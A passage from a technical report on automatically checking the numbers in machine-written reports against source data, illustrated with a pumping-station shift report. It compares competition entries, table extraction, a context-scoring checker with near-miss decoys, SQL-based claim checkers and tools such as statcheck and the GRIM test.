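NIJL's entry used a classifier to predict what each number measured, much as the Relation Generation metric does. It added a coreference tool, which links words like "he" to the person they refer to, and this probably helps explain its higher recall. It also used separate rules to find wrong names and words, partly by consulting a human-written story about the same game. A plant would have no such story, so precision on names would probably be lower there.

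Laval's software used a cruder rule that matched numbers to names without working out which statistic the sentence meant. In the pumping station example, this rule would flag claim 2, because none of pump B's values is 71.4. It would pass claim 3, because 64.0 is one of pump A's values, although it is the mean and not the maximum.

The rule also raises false alarms when a sentence names two things. "Pumps A and B averaged 118 and 96 m³/h" contains four pairs of a pump and a number. Pump A with 96 and pump B with 118 have no match, so a program that requires every pair to match wrongly flags both numbers. This may be one reason about two-thirds of Laval's number flags were wrong.

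Eurecom's entry is the closest to a lookup by channel name. *Automatic Verification of Data Summaries*, by Rezgui, Saeed and Papotti, describes a program that turns each claim into a database query. The program first searches for trigger words such as "points" or "rebounds" and takes the number next to them. It identifies the row from the player's or team's name, and a trained classifier chooses one of 15 columns. A second classifier decides whether the claim needs a simple lookup or a comparison of two values. For a sentence that gave the player Bradley Beal 18 points, five rebounds and seven assists, the queries returned 18, 5 and 4, so the program flagged the assists.

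The method works well on that sentence, but it caught only a fifth of the wrong numbers in the competition. Rezgui and colleagues give three main reasons. The program couldn't match "he" or "the visiting team" to a name, so it skipped sentences without one. It couldn't retrieve figures that covered several games. It also failed to recognise some expressions, such as "6-for-13", as claims.

None of the three is precise enough to send its flags straight to an operator. Even NIJL's flags on numbers would be wrong more often than right, although the stories were full of errors. The best automatic entry, which gave a trained language model the sentence and some relevant facts, did better than all three on numbers.

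### Newer ways to extract claims

Later systems extracted statistics from the same basketball stories more accurately. In *Text-to-Table*, Wu, Zhang and Li (2021) trained a language model to turn a whole story back into a table of statistics. They scored the tables by F1 over cells, counting a cell as correct only if its value, row and column were all right.

| Method | Team statistics | Player statistics |
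|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction within a sentence | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Relation extraction across sentences | 75.7 | 80.8 |
| Text to table, larger model | 86.3 | 86.8 |

These results are for human-written stories, and a score of 87 still leaves many cells missing or wrong. The extractor can also misattribute numbers itself. In one story, Rajon Rondo had 18 assists, 7 points and 8 rebounds. A basic version of the model left out a column and so put the 7 under personal fouls and the 8 under points. A checker using that table would have flagged two correct numbers. Wu and colleagues prevented many such shifts by forcing every row to have the same number of cells.

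General-purpose language models can now extract claims without special training, but they make mistakes. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), GPT-5 filled in 94.9% of fields correctly on financial texts but got every field right in only 70% of documents. Gemini 3 Pro filled in 93.5% of fields correctly and got every field right in 62.4% of documents. The newest models are probably better, but a numeric claim has five fields, and one wrong field is enough to send the lookup to the wrong record. If 1% of a plant's reported numbers are wrong, misreading 5% of the correct ones could produce about five false flags for every true one.

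Two recent benchmarks turn claims into questions instead of triples. *T2R-bench* (2025), which tests reports written from real industrial tables, selects sentences that contain numbers and has a model write a question for each, with the reported number as the expected answer. Three other models then write code to answer the question from the table. *MM-ReportBench* (2026) uses database queries in the same way and accepts a claim if at least two of the three models agree within 1%. The code can calculate values as well as look them up, so this approach can cover sums and averages that are not stored in the source data.

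All three models answer the same question, so the vote protects against a faulty query but not a faulty question. For claim 2, the right question is "What was pump B's maximum bearing temperature?" If the question instead asked for the station's maximum bearing temperature, all three models could correctly answer 71.4 °C, and the claim would pass. *MM-ReportBench* gives the model that writes the questions both the source tables and the reported values, so the model might write a question whose answer matches the reported value. A safer design would hide the table's values and replace the reported number with a blank before asking the model what the missing number is said to measure.

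Ordinary code should also do the final lookup, because language models can pick the wrong cell. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' answers about tables cited a wrong cell or left out a relevant one. On one set of questions, the rate was 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b, 14.0% for Qwen3-8B and 35.5% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Telling Qwen3-8B not to miscite or omit anything reduced its rate only to 12.5%. The paper attributes many of these errors to tables with dense, similar rows and columns, which are common in plant data.

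### Matching words to channel names

Plants usually identify each channel by a tag, a short code that operators rarely use in full sentences. At the pumping station, the tags for the bearing temperatures of pumps A and B might be TI-101A and TI-101B. The checker needs a tag dictionary that lists each code with its equipment, quantity, unit and the phrases people use for it, such as "the bearing on A". The same problem occurs in basketball, where writers often call the Knicks "New York", but it is much larger in a plant with thousands of channels.

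The program shouldn't match tags by similar spelling, as search tools often do to allow for typing errors. TI-101A and TI-101B share six of their seven characters but belong to different machines. Matching by spelling would also miss that "TI-101A" and "the bearing on A" mean the same thing. If a tag is misspelled, the program should therefore leave the claim undecided. Tags may also not be unique, so for a recurring block name like the one in Fu and Gabriel's power plant, the program would also need the block's location.

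Sometimes a phrase fits several channels, as "the bearing" does at a station with two pumps. The program should then check the number against every candidate channel and leave the claim undecided if only some of them match. If it flagged only numbers that match none of the candidates, it would never catch a number taken from one pump and attributed to the other, because that number still matches the pump it came from.

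Another option is to have the model attach a tag and a statistic to each number as it writes, hidden from the operator. The program then has much less to infer, but it must still check that the tag agrees with the sentence. If the sentence gives pump B a peak of 71.4 °C and the hidden tag is TI-101A, which belongs to another pump, the value matches the tag's record even though the sentence names the wrong pump. Checking that the tag and sentence agree is easier than finding the channel from the words alone.

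### Pronouns, lists and time windows

A report can contain the right numbers and still make it hard to tell what they measure. *StructText* (2025), which had models turn tables into written reports, found that numbers and dates were well preserved, with F1 scores above 0.9, but that the links between values and their labels became harder to recover. Pronouns can obscure these links, as in "Pump A's pressure was well above pump B's. Its bearing peaked at 71.4 °C." The temperature here is pump A's, but a coreference tool that chose the nearest name would assign it to pump B and flag a correct number as wrong. An operator could make the same mistake, so the best fix is to have the model repeat the pump's name in every sentence that contains a measurement.

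An extraction program needs a rule for matching names to numbers in lists. In "Pumps A and B averaged 118 and 96 m³/h respectively", the names and numbers pair up in order. Eurecom's program matched them in order in all sentences that compared two teams, with or without the word "respectively". That would fail on "The Kings lost to the Nets, 107–99", where the winning score comes first although the winner comes second. An extraction program should match by order only where the wording clearly calls for it, and leave the claims undecided if the counts differ, as with three pumps and two numbers.

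If the extractor drops the time window, the checker can confirm a wrong number. The corrupted claim from earlier was that pump A's discharge pressure averaged 6.2 bar in the last hour. If the extractor misses "in the last hour", the checker looks up the shift average instead, finds that it matches, and confirms the claim. If the true average for the hour was 5.9 bar and the report gives that figure, the same mistake makes the checker flag a correct number.

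If nothing in the passage mentions a time, the program can assume the number covers the whole shift. Otherwise it needs a start and end time, which may come from an earlier sentence or, for a phrase like "since the restart", from the event log. If the table has no figure for that period, the program should calculate it from the readings or leave the claim undecided. It should never use the whole-shift figure instead.

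## Scoring the context and testing against near-miss values

To look up a result by name, a program must identify which record a sentence refers to. This was hard with the AI research agents' folders because each agent chose its own names for its results, such as "half_chain_entropy_bits" or "heldout_params_P", and no dictionary linked those names to the phrases in its paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that starts with the value, finds every record that matches it, and measures how many words the sentence shares with each record's labels, without having to fill in the claim's fields. The checker uses no trained model, so it gives the same verdict every time, and a reader can see which record and score led to it.

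### Scoring the words around a number

The checker compares two sets of words. The claim's context, C, contains the meaningful words in the 160 characters around the number. If the number is in a table, C comes from its row label, column header and caption instead. The record's labels, E, contain the words in the file and folder names, plus the names the agent's code gave the value. For a value in a log, the whole line serves as its label.

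For each record whose value matches and that survives the bulk-data filter, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words in both sets, |C ∪ E| is the number in either, and |C| is the number in the context. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no words in common score 0. The claim gets the score of its best-matching record.

Dividing by √|C ∪ E| penalises long, generic labels. A thirty-word log line will share a few words with almost any sentence, and without this penalty it could outscore a short label that fits exactly. The researchers also tried an ordinary cosine, which uses |E| in place of |C ∪ E|, and the share of label words that occur in the context, but neither did better.

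A claim needs a score of at least 0.12. Scores tend to be low because contexts usually contain many words that no label would include. Suppose the context has 15 meaningful words and the label has 6. If they share two words, the score is 2 / (√19 · √15), or 0.118, which just fails. If they share three, it is 0.183. In a typical sentence, the threshold amounts to about three shared words.

One agent's paper gave the "half-chain entropy" of a quantum system as 0.8749 bits. Two records matched that value, and the better match, "half_chain_entropy_bits" at 0.87487, scored 0.38. The checker certified the number, and the annotator agreed. Another agent reported a training setting of 0.1000 as a result. The best match for that number scored 0.11, so the checker narrowly refused it.

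### Ten near misses

A good score can still be a coincidence. Suppose a results file lists a method's error under a hundred slightly different conditions, with nearly the same labels. An invented error value in the right range would probably match one of the hundred, and the labels would fit the sentence well.

To guard against this, the checker keeps the sentence and changes the number. It adds and subtracts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place, which gives ten decoys. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It scores each decoy exactly as it scored the real number, and a decoy that matches no record scores 0. Then it calculates

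p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / (1 + number of decoys)

If the claim beats all ten decoys, p is 1/11, or 0.091. If one decoy ties with it, p is 2/11, or 0.18. The checker requires p to be at most 0.1, so a single tie prevents certification.

Statisticians use the same formula for Monte Carlo tests, which compare a real result with simulated ones. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains the added 1. If there is no real effect, the number of simulations that beat the real result is equally likely to be anything from zero to all of them, so with ten simulations the chance that none does is 1 in 11, not zero. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, note that the formula gives a valid p-value when the simulations are independent random draws from the results expected if there were no real effect.

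The checker sets its decoys at fixed distances from the reported value rather than drawing them at random. So 0.091 is better read as a rank, meaning that the reported value fits the files better than its ten neighbors do, and not as a 9% chance that the certification is wrong.

The near-miss values are meant to expose numbers that match by luck. They can also expose a misattributed number, if one of them has a record whose labels fit the sentence at least as well. Otherwise the misattributed number scores higher than all of them, because it is a real measurement with a matching record.

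The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. It labels the number "untraced" if no record outside the bulk data matches it, and "unattributed" in all other cases.

### What the checker certified

Across the 211 labeled results, the checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval: 84 to 97%). On the held-out papers, 27 of 29 were correct. The researchers fixed both thresholds before anyone labeled a number, so they could not have tuned them to the labels.

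Certification recall was much lower. After reweighting, the checker confirmed 34% of the correct numbers in the held-out papers and 39% in a test half of the development sample. It settled 23% of all the results in the held-out papers, and a person still had to check the rest.

Removing the score threshold raises held-out recall to 51% and lowers precision from 95% to 88%, both reweighted. Also accepting a value when one decoy ties or outscores it raises recall to 55%, but the checker then certifies 8.7% of values that are certainly wrong.

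That last figure comes from an eleventh decoy, 7 units above the reported number, which the checker does not use to calculate p. Because this decoy is wrong by construction, the share of such decoys that the checker would certify estimates its false certification rate without labels. The estimate is 1.3% for the strict setting. The table shows how much each part of the checker contributes.

| Rule | Certified | Correct | Certification precision | Certification recall, reweighted | Decoys certified |
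|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Value occurs outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 100% | 71.7% |
| The same, with a context score of at least 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 92% | 54% | 18.9% |
| Decoy test with no score threshold | 120 | 104 | 87% | 51% | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoy test | 85 | 78 | 92% | 35% | 1.3% |

The context score catches most misattributed values. Adding it reduces the number of wrong results that get through from 48 to 8, because a value from the wrong experiment usually has labels that don't fit the sentence.

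Adding the decoy test to the context score barely helps with the labeled errors. It rejects 18 more numbers, 17 of which are correct. But it cuts false certification of decoys from 18.9% to 1.3%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the context score guards against misattribution and the decoy test against coincidental matches. They keep both because a checker shouldn't certify values that don't exist.

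Used alone, the decoy test accepts 16 wrong results instead of 48, so it must also catch many misattributed numbers, presumably ones from files full of similar values. But it catches almost no misattributed numbers that the context score misses. A plant that searches only a small table of averages and maximums, where coincidences are rare, might reasonably drop the decoy test and confirm about half of its correct numbers instead of a third.

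### Exact words did better than meanings

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings should show that "peaked" and "maximum" are related, which counting shared words can't do. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried replacing the word score with the similarity between embeddings from a small, popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and compared the two methods on 129 results not used for tuning.

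| Method | Certified | Correct | Certification precision | Certification recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words and decoy test | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Embeddings, no decoy test | 21 | 20 | 95% | 21% |
| Embeddings and decoy test | 54 | 40 | 74% | 43% |

In the decoy test, embeddings were no more precise than accepting any value that occurs in the files. The researchers attribute this to names like "heldout_params_P", whose meaning depends on their exact parts. One short part can distinguish a standard deviation from a mean, and an embedding tends to lose that distinction.

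Medical coding has a similar problem, because injuries on the left and right sides have separate codes. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026) found that embeddings captured the general topic of a diagnosis well but needed a further model to pick the exact code. Embeddings also have trouble distinguishing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models preferred the right answer 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%, and a model from the MiniLM family did no better than guessing. The checker compares values separately, so this doesn't directly explain its results, but it does suggest that embeddings would struggle with channel names that differ only in a digit.

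### Why correct numbers go uncertified

Most of the numbers that the checker didn't certify were correct: annotators found a proper source for 80 of the 126. If a plant treated every uncertified number as an error, it would catch 46 of the 53 wrong ones, an error recall of 87%, but 63% of its flags would be false. If only 1% of the plant's numbers were wrong and the checker certified a third of the correct ones, at least 98% of the flags would be false.

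Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 correct numbers that the checker had missed in part of the development sample.

| What happened | Numbers | A similar case at the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| The right record beat every decoy but scored just under 0.12 | 13 | One long sentence gives pressure, temperature and flow for both pumps, so most of its words have nothing to do with any one record |
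| The right record fitted, but decoys fitted equally well | 6 | The table also lists each hour's average pressure under almost the same label |
| A different record scored highest | 18 | A wordy log line happens to contain the value and outscores the proper record |

Shorter sentences would help with the long-sentence problem, and clear, distinct labels would help with the rest. Planted text can be written with both, so it could do better than 34%.

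It could also do worse, because recall probably depends on how the files are labeled. The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in astra-6's papers and 63% in those of sol-5.6, another OpenAI agent, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to real differences in how traceable the numbers were, citing the labeled sample, where the checker certified about half of the correct numbers for sol-5.6 and about half for the other agents combined.

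That comparison is weak because the researchers drew about 40% of the labeled sample from certified numbers, which would bring the two rates closer together. If the checker certified 63% of sol-5.6's numbers and 92% of those were right, it must have confirmed at least 58% of that agent's correct numbers. It could have confirmed that large a share for an agent with 17% certified only if fewer than 30% of that agent's numbers were correct. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some agents' files were harder to match.

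### Pump A's temperature under pump B's name

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the checker only on research papers. Applying the checker's formulas to the invented pumping station is an illustration rather than a measured result, but it shows a serious weakness.

Claim 2 says that pump B's bearing temperature peaked at 71.4 °C. Suppose the program keeps single letters and treats "peaked" as "maximum". The context then has five words: pump, B, maximum, bearing, temperature. Only one record in the table has the value 71.4, and its labels are pump, A, maximum, bearing, temperature. The two sets share four words and contain six between them, so the score is

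4 / (√6 · √5) = 4 / √30 ≈ 0.73

This is six times the threshold. The ten decoys range from 70.4 to 72.4, and none of them is in the table, so the claim scores higher than all of them. The checker therefore accepts the claim that pump B peaked at 71.4 °C, although that was pump A's peak.

| Claim | Best-matching record | Score | Decoys | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pump A's pressure averaged 6.2 bar | Pump A's mean pressure | 1.00 | 6.8 matches pump A's maximum pressure and scores 0.73 | Certified, correctly |
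| 2: pump B's temperature peaked at 71.4 °C | Pump A's maximum temperature | 0.73 | No match | Certified, wrongly |
| 3: pump A's temperature peaked at 64.0 °C | Pump A's mean temperature, tied with pump B's maximum | 0.73 | No match | Certified, wrongly |
| 6: pump A's pressure was 29% higher | None | | | Untraced |

The checker skips claims 4 and 5 because they are whole numbers. It therefore certifies exactly the three numbers that passed the presence check, and two of them are wrong.

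The example makes the favorable assumption that the program matches synonyms. If "averaged" and "mean" count as different words, claim 1 scores only 0.73, the same as its decoy of 6.8 bar, so claim 1 is not certified. Claims 2 and 3 still pass. If the program drops single letters, as many text-processing programs do, the labels of pumps A and B become identical and claim 2 gets a perfect score.

Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. When two names have n words each and differ in one, the score is (n − 1) / √(n(n + 1)). It is 0.73 for five words and 0.86 for ten, so twins with longer, more descriptive names score higher. A threshold high enough to reject them would also have rejected the half-chain entropy, which was correct and scored 0.38.

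The checker misses wrong time windows in much the same way. The context of "Pump A's discharge pressure averaged 6.2 bar in the last hour" matches the whole-shift record except for the words "last" and "hour". Those two words lower the score from 1.00 to 0.71, and the checker still certifies the claim.

A lookup by name flags claim 2 because it uses the words to choose the record, so a wrong pump name leads it to a different record. The context-scoring checker first discards every record whose value isn't 71.4, so it never considers the record for pump B's maximum, even though that record's labels fit the sentence perfectly. A wrong pump name only lowers the scores of the records that remain.

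### Plants with many twin channels

In the research papers, a value from the wrong experiment often had visibly different labels. At a plant with forty similar pumps, the wrong record will usually differ from the right one by a single letter or digit, so we shouldn't expect the 92% precision to hold for the errors that matter most there.

A plant might not notice that its checker misses swaps between twins. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 numbers are wrong, all 10 are such swaps, and the checker certifies all of them along with 330 correct numbers. Certification precision is then 330 of 340, or 97%, which is higher than in the study, even though the checker has caught no errors. Engineers should test the checker on planted swaps and measure the share it certifies.

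Nearly identical names are common in real installations. *SPIN* (2026), a study of planning agents for industrial maintenance, uses a site with Chillers 3, 4, 6 and 9 and channels such as "Chiller 9 Condenser Water Flow". If another chiller has the same channel, the two names differ in one word out of five, as in claim 2. Böhm, Sawicki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Consolidation Of Dispersed DSO Data Resources Into A Consistent Digital Twin*, describe a mix-up at a Swiss grid operator, where readings from the low-voltage side of a transformer were assigned to its high-voltage side in a simulation model. Technicians had used the substation's name for several components inside it, and knew from context which one they meant. The researchers recommend a naming scheme that distinguishes the components at each site, which any checker that relies on names also needs.

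Once the names are distinct, the program can treat the equipment's name as a requirement instead of one word among many. *CRASM-Gate* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests this idea on a related task, matching signals between industrial data standards. In the harder cases, several candidates measured the same kind of quantity. The researchers' program got all 960 of these right, while programs that relied on text search or simple rules got none. Their program looks for the specific context the signal is meant for, subtracts points when a candidate belongs to the wrong machine, and can decline to choose when two candidates score almost the same. The researchers built the cases themselves and always included the deciding context, so real reports would be harder.

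In their work on financial filings, Zhu and colleagues require five fields of each claim to match the source: the entity, the concept, the period, the unit and the scope, such as one firm or a whole group. On questions about a group's combined shareholding, about 91% of the agents' numbers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the five-field check. Such a check is hard to implement correctly. Fixing bugs in it raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to the model's answers.

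If the writing model names the source of each number, the checker doesn't have to search for it, but the number can still match a value that belongs to something else. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an AI research system tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of its experiment log, and a program checks that the two numbers agree within 5%. Of 639 numbers, 627 passed, and at most four of the failures were real mismatches. But the program compares only the numbers, so it would pass a sentence that attributed pump A's maximum of 71.4 to pump B and cited pump A's log line.

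The decoys could also change. Laboratories that identify proteins have long used decoys, searching their measurements against shuffled or reversed protein sequences as well as real ones. According to *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics*, the idea is that matches to these false sequences are a good model of wrong matches to real ones. *Observations from the Proteomics Bench* warns that the method has problems when the decoys don't resemble the real errors. At a plant with many twins, the real error is a correct temperature under the wrong name, and a slightly shifted temperature doesn't resemble it.

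A better decoy for claim 2 would keep 71.4 °C and change "pump B" to "pump A". The altered sentence would match the record and score 1.00, higher than the original's 0.73, so the checker would not certify the claim. For claim 1, changing the pump would lower the score from 1.00 to 0.73, and the claim would still pass. Changing "maximum" to "mean" would catch the error in claim 3 in the same way. This variant is untested, and it needs a list of which channels are twins. The tag dictionary could supply that list if someone who knows the plant settles the unclear cases. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes a system that links live plant data to a model of the process and, in such cases, stops to ask the operator which machine a tag belongs to.

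## Checking numbers that were computed, not copied

Looking up each claim by name left two of the pump report's six numbers undecided: the combined flow of 214 m³/h and the 29% difference in pressure. Both are correct, but neither is in the table. If the report had wrongly given the combined flow as 236 m³/h, the checker would have had no recorded total to compare it with. Differences, changes over time, averages across several channels and comparisons between pumps all cause the same problem.

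### Redoing the calculation

A checker can settle these claims by recalculating the number. It works out the operation from the wording, finds the record for each input by name, calculates the result, and compares it with the reported number using the usual half-unit tolerance. In claim 5, "together" indicates a sum and "the pumps" indicates two mean flows. In claim 6, "above" indicates a percentage difference, and the value for the pump named after "above" is the base. The table also includes a wrong version of each claim.

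| Claim | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together the pumps delivered 214 m³/h | 118 + 96 | 214 | Certify |
| Together the pumps delivered 236 m³/h | 118 + 96 | 214 | Flag |
| Pump A's discharge pressure was 29% above pump B's | (6.2 − 4.8) / 4.8 | 29.2% | Certify |
| Pump B's discharge pressure was 29% below pump A's | (6.2 − 4.8) / 6.2 | 22.6% | Flag |

A model could get 236 by counting pump A twice. The number in the last row was right for the original sentence, but turning the sentence around changed the base.

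Rounded inputs can cause false alarms. If a table lists 6.2 bar and 4.8 bar, the unrounded values could be anywhere from 6.15 to 6.25 and from 4.75 to 4.85, so the first could exceed the second by 26.8% to 31.6%. A model working from the unrounded data could correctly write 30%, but a checker using the rounded table would get 29.2% and flag it. The checker should calculate from unrounded values. If it has only the rounded ones, it should leave any result within the possible range undecided.

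Some numbers can't be recalculated from a summary table. The two flows, which peaked at 130 and 105 m³/h, have a combined peak of 235 only if they peaked at the same moment, so the checker needs the minute-by-minute log. Averages can be ambiguous. The plain average of the two discharge pressures is 5.5 bar, but weighting each by its pump's flow gives 5.6. The inputs must also be defined the same way, to avoid the mismatched totals that Liu and colleagues described.

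### Why trying every operation fails

A program that tries every operation on every pair of values, and accepts the claim if any result matches, doesn't have to interpret the sentence, but like a presence check it can accept wrong numbers that match by coincidence. The ten values in the pumping station's table already give 45 sums, 45 differences and 90 ratios that a wrong number could match.

Combining only values with the same unit doesn't solve this. Those pairs give 26 percentage differences, which cover 11 of the 30 whole percentages from 1% to 30% after rounding. If the report gave a wrong percentage in that range instead of 29%, the claim would have about a one in three chance of passing. The reversed claim in the table above would also pass, because pump B's mean pressure happens to be 29% below pump A's *maximum*. Using one channel's 480 readings instead of ten table entries would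 give 114,960 pairs.

### Turning claims into database queries

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) presents AggChecker, which marks suspicious numbers in a text much as a spell checker marks words. AggChecker translates each claim into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs the query and checks whether the result rounds to the reported value. The queries can count, add or average rows and find minimums, maximums and percentages. They can't compare two rows, so AggChecker could check claim 5 but not claim 6.

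It is often unclear which query a sentence describes, so the program runs tens of thousands of candidates for a typical article. It ranks them by how well they fit the nearby words and the pattern of the article's other claims, and by whether their results match the reported number. Jo and colleagues treat a match as strong evidence that the query is the right one, because most published claims are true.

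One of their examples is an article on suspensions in American football, which says that one lifetime ban was for gambling. Two of the candidate queries were:

| Query | Result | Probability after running it |
|---|---|---|
| Count lifetime bans for gambling | 1 | 0.197 |
| Count all suspensions for gambling | 5 | 0.059 |

Before running the queries, the program rated the second about 3.6 times as likely as the first. The first query's result matched the article's "one", which reversed the order, and the program chose the right query. But if the article had wrongly said "five", the second query's result would have matched, and the program would probably have missed the error. This problem is milder than the one with trying every operation, because the article's wording still limits which queries rank highly.

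AggChecker works best with a person who can correct it. Jo and colleagues tested it on 53 articles containing 392 claims and found errors in roughly a third of the articles. Without human help, it detected wrong claims with higher recall and precision than earlier programs for fact-checking and database questions. In a user study, people checked claims six times as fast with AggChecker as with an ordinary SQL interface. But they used its first suggestion for only 44.5% of the claims and had to write their own query for 12.8%.

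*Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for checking the International Energy Agency's annual report, which is more than 600 pages long. The 2018 edition contained 1,539 statistical claims. Three experts checked each one, which took a team months. Four classifiers trained on those past checks suggest the table, row, columns and formula for a new claim. Experts confirm or correct the table, row and columns, and then the program tries the formulas.

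To check a claim that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, the system would choose the demand row, the 2016 and 2017 columns, and a growth formula. If the report gave 2.5%, no query for 2017 would match, and the system would suggest 3%. The query has to use the year in the claim. In the same table, demand rises 2.6% from 2017 to 2018 (from 22,209 to 22,793 terawatt-hours), so a program that could choose any year would accept a false claim of 2.6% for 2017.

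With Scrutinizer, the agency's checkers verified more than one claim a minute, in about half the usual time and with no loss of accuracy. Karagiannis and colleagues point out that a failed search can mean either that the claim is wrong or that the program never tried the right formula. The agency's checks used hundreds of combinations of functions. A shift report probably needs a few dozen at most, so engineers could write them by hand. Even then, the program should flag a claim only if it has identified the formula and inputs and the result differs. If it can't identify them, it should leave the claim undecided.

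Neither test shows how well such a program would do alone on a plant's reports. The nearest evidence is that Eurecom's entry in the 2021 competition, which drew on Scrutinizer's approach, had low error recall.

### Checking a document against itself

Some programs check whether the numbers in a document agree with one another, which requires no outside data. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built Skepthical, a reviewer for scientific papers described in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. One of its modules checks numbers in four steps.

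1. Two language models from different companies read the paper separately and list numerical statements to check. For each, they copy out the number and at least eight consecutive words around it, and choose one of eleven kinds of check.
2. Ordinary code keeps a statement only if both models gave the same passage, number and kind of check.
3. A third model sees the passage and the kind of check, but not the extracted number, and reports which number is printed there. If its answer differs, the program drops the statement.
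4. A fixed function for that kind of check does the arithmetic.

The eleven checks cover row totals, column totals, other sums, percentages that should add up to 100, percentages of a stated quantity, ratios, differences, rounding, whole numbers that should be equal, constants that recur in the paper, and agreement between the abstract and the body. Another model then reads the whole paper for anything these checks missed, and the report marks that model's findings as not verified by code.

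Zubeldia and colleagues planted 45 numerical errors in 15 astrophysics papers and another 45 in 15 machine-learning papers. For one error, they changed a running time from 4 to 6 minutes in a sentence about a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours. The table shows how many of the errors several systems found.

| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, all modules | 80.0% | 91.1% |
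| GPT-5.5, asked in one sentence for a referee report | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent, same instructions | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Skepthical's totals include errors that its general reviewers found. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 36 of the 45 errors. The numerics module found 27 of them, or 60% of all 45, and some of those may have come from the final model rather than the fixed code. The module missed the other 18 because it never selected the relevant statements. It requires both models to choose the same passage, which probably prevents many misreadings but may also discard statements worth checking.

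The fixed functions therefore gave Skepthical no clear lead over a strong model reading the paper alone. Running code did help the coding agent on astrophysics, where it wrote its own checking scripts. Fixed functions still have an advantage for a plant, because an engineer can see which calculation produced a flag and reproduce the result. On unaltered papers, reviewers judged only 3 to 4% of Skepthical's flags clearly false, although that figure covers all kinds of error, not just numerical ones.

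In the pump report, a check like this would show that flows of 118 and 104 don't add up to 214, but not which number was wrong. It would also miss the invented 104 if the model had used it to calculate the total. Recalculating from the data catches both errors.

Researchers were checking papers this way long before language models. The program statcheck finds test results in psychology papers and recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom printed beside it. (A newer tool called StatCheck, mentioned in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), does something different: it finds statistical databases for journalists, who then check the claim themselves.)

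The GRIM test checks averages of whole numbers. An average m, given to d decimals, of n whole numbers is possible only if some whole number k satisfies

|k/n − m| ≤ ½ · 10^(−d)

Suppose a report says that pump B averaged 2.4 alarms per shift over four shifts. Nine alarms would give 2.25 and ten would give 2.5, so 2.4 is impossible. This test can find errors only when the number of values averaged is less than 10^d, where d is the number of decimal places reported, because otherwise every average is possible. It therefore can't check an average of 480 readings given to one or two decimals, but it could catch errors in small counts such as starts, trips and alarms.

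### Errors that every automatic entry missed

In the 2021 competition, every automatic entry missed the same 84 (14%) of the 622 mistakes in the test stories. Thomson and Reiter sorted these 84 by sentence type.

| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 27 | A player credited with someone else's 29 points | "Pump B's bearing peaked at 71.4 °C" |
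| Comparison | 26 | A team "out-scoring" its opponent 28–28 | "Pump B delivered more than pump A" |
| "Only other" | 14 | "The only other Net to reach double figures" | "Pump B was the only other pump to exceed 60 °C" |
| Data from outside the game | 11 | A player's average over earlier games | "Pump B's flow was above its weekly average" |
| Group of players | 6 | A wrong statement about a pair of players | "Both bearings stayed below 70 °C" |

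Only the first row contains facts that a checker could look up. To check an "only other" sentence, the checker must confirm that the named pump exceeded 60 °C, find which other pumps did, and see whether the report has already mentioned all of them. Checking the sentence about both bearings requires the maximum temperature for each pump. That sentence is false because pump A's maximum was 71.4 °C.

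Wrong cardinal numbers, such as "20" or "twenty", made up a third of all the mistakes but only 8% of the 84 that no entry caught. Together, the entries caught about 97% of the wrong cardinal numbers, missing about 7 of roughly 205. Combining the entries wouldn't give a usable checker, since most of the number flags from three of the four were false. But the results suggest that the hardest errors to detect are in words that depend on a calculation. Thomson and colleagues expect such errors to become the main problem as writing systems get better at copying simple facts.

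### Words that imply a number

"Pump A's discharge pressure was stable" contains no digits, but whether it is true depends on the readings. A checker that starts by finding numbers will skip this claim, and will also skip "within normal limits" in the patient summary. To catch such claims, the checker needs a list of these words and phrases, with a calculation and usually a threshold for each.

Karagiannis and colleagues distinguish explicit claims, which state a number, from "general claims", which don't. In one example, the energy report says that oil use "scarcely grows" after 2025. Scrutinizer can calculate the growth, 0.012 million barrels a day per year, but an expert has to decide whether that counts as "scarcely". The agency's past checks often don't help. For a claim that consumption was "very high", one checker might write a query with a threshold of 100, while another might just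 look at the value and approve the claim without recording a threshold. The threshold also depends on the field, because "aggressive" growth in energy may be ordinary in another market.

A plant has some thresholds already and would have to choose the others.

| Wording | What to calculate | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
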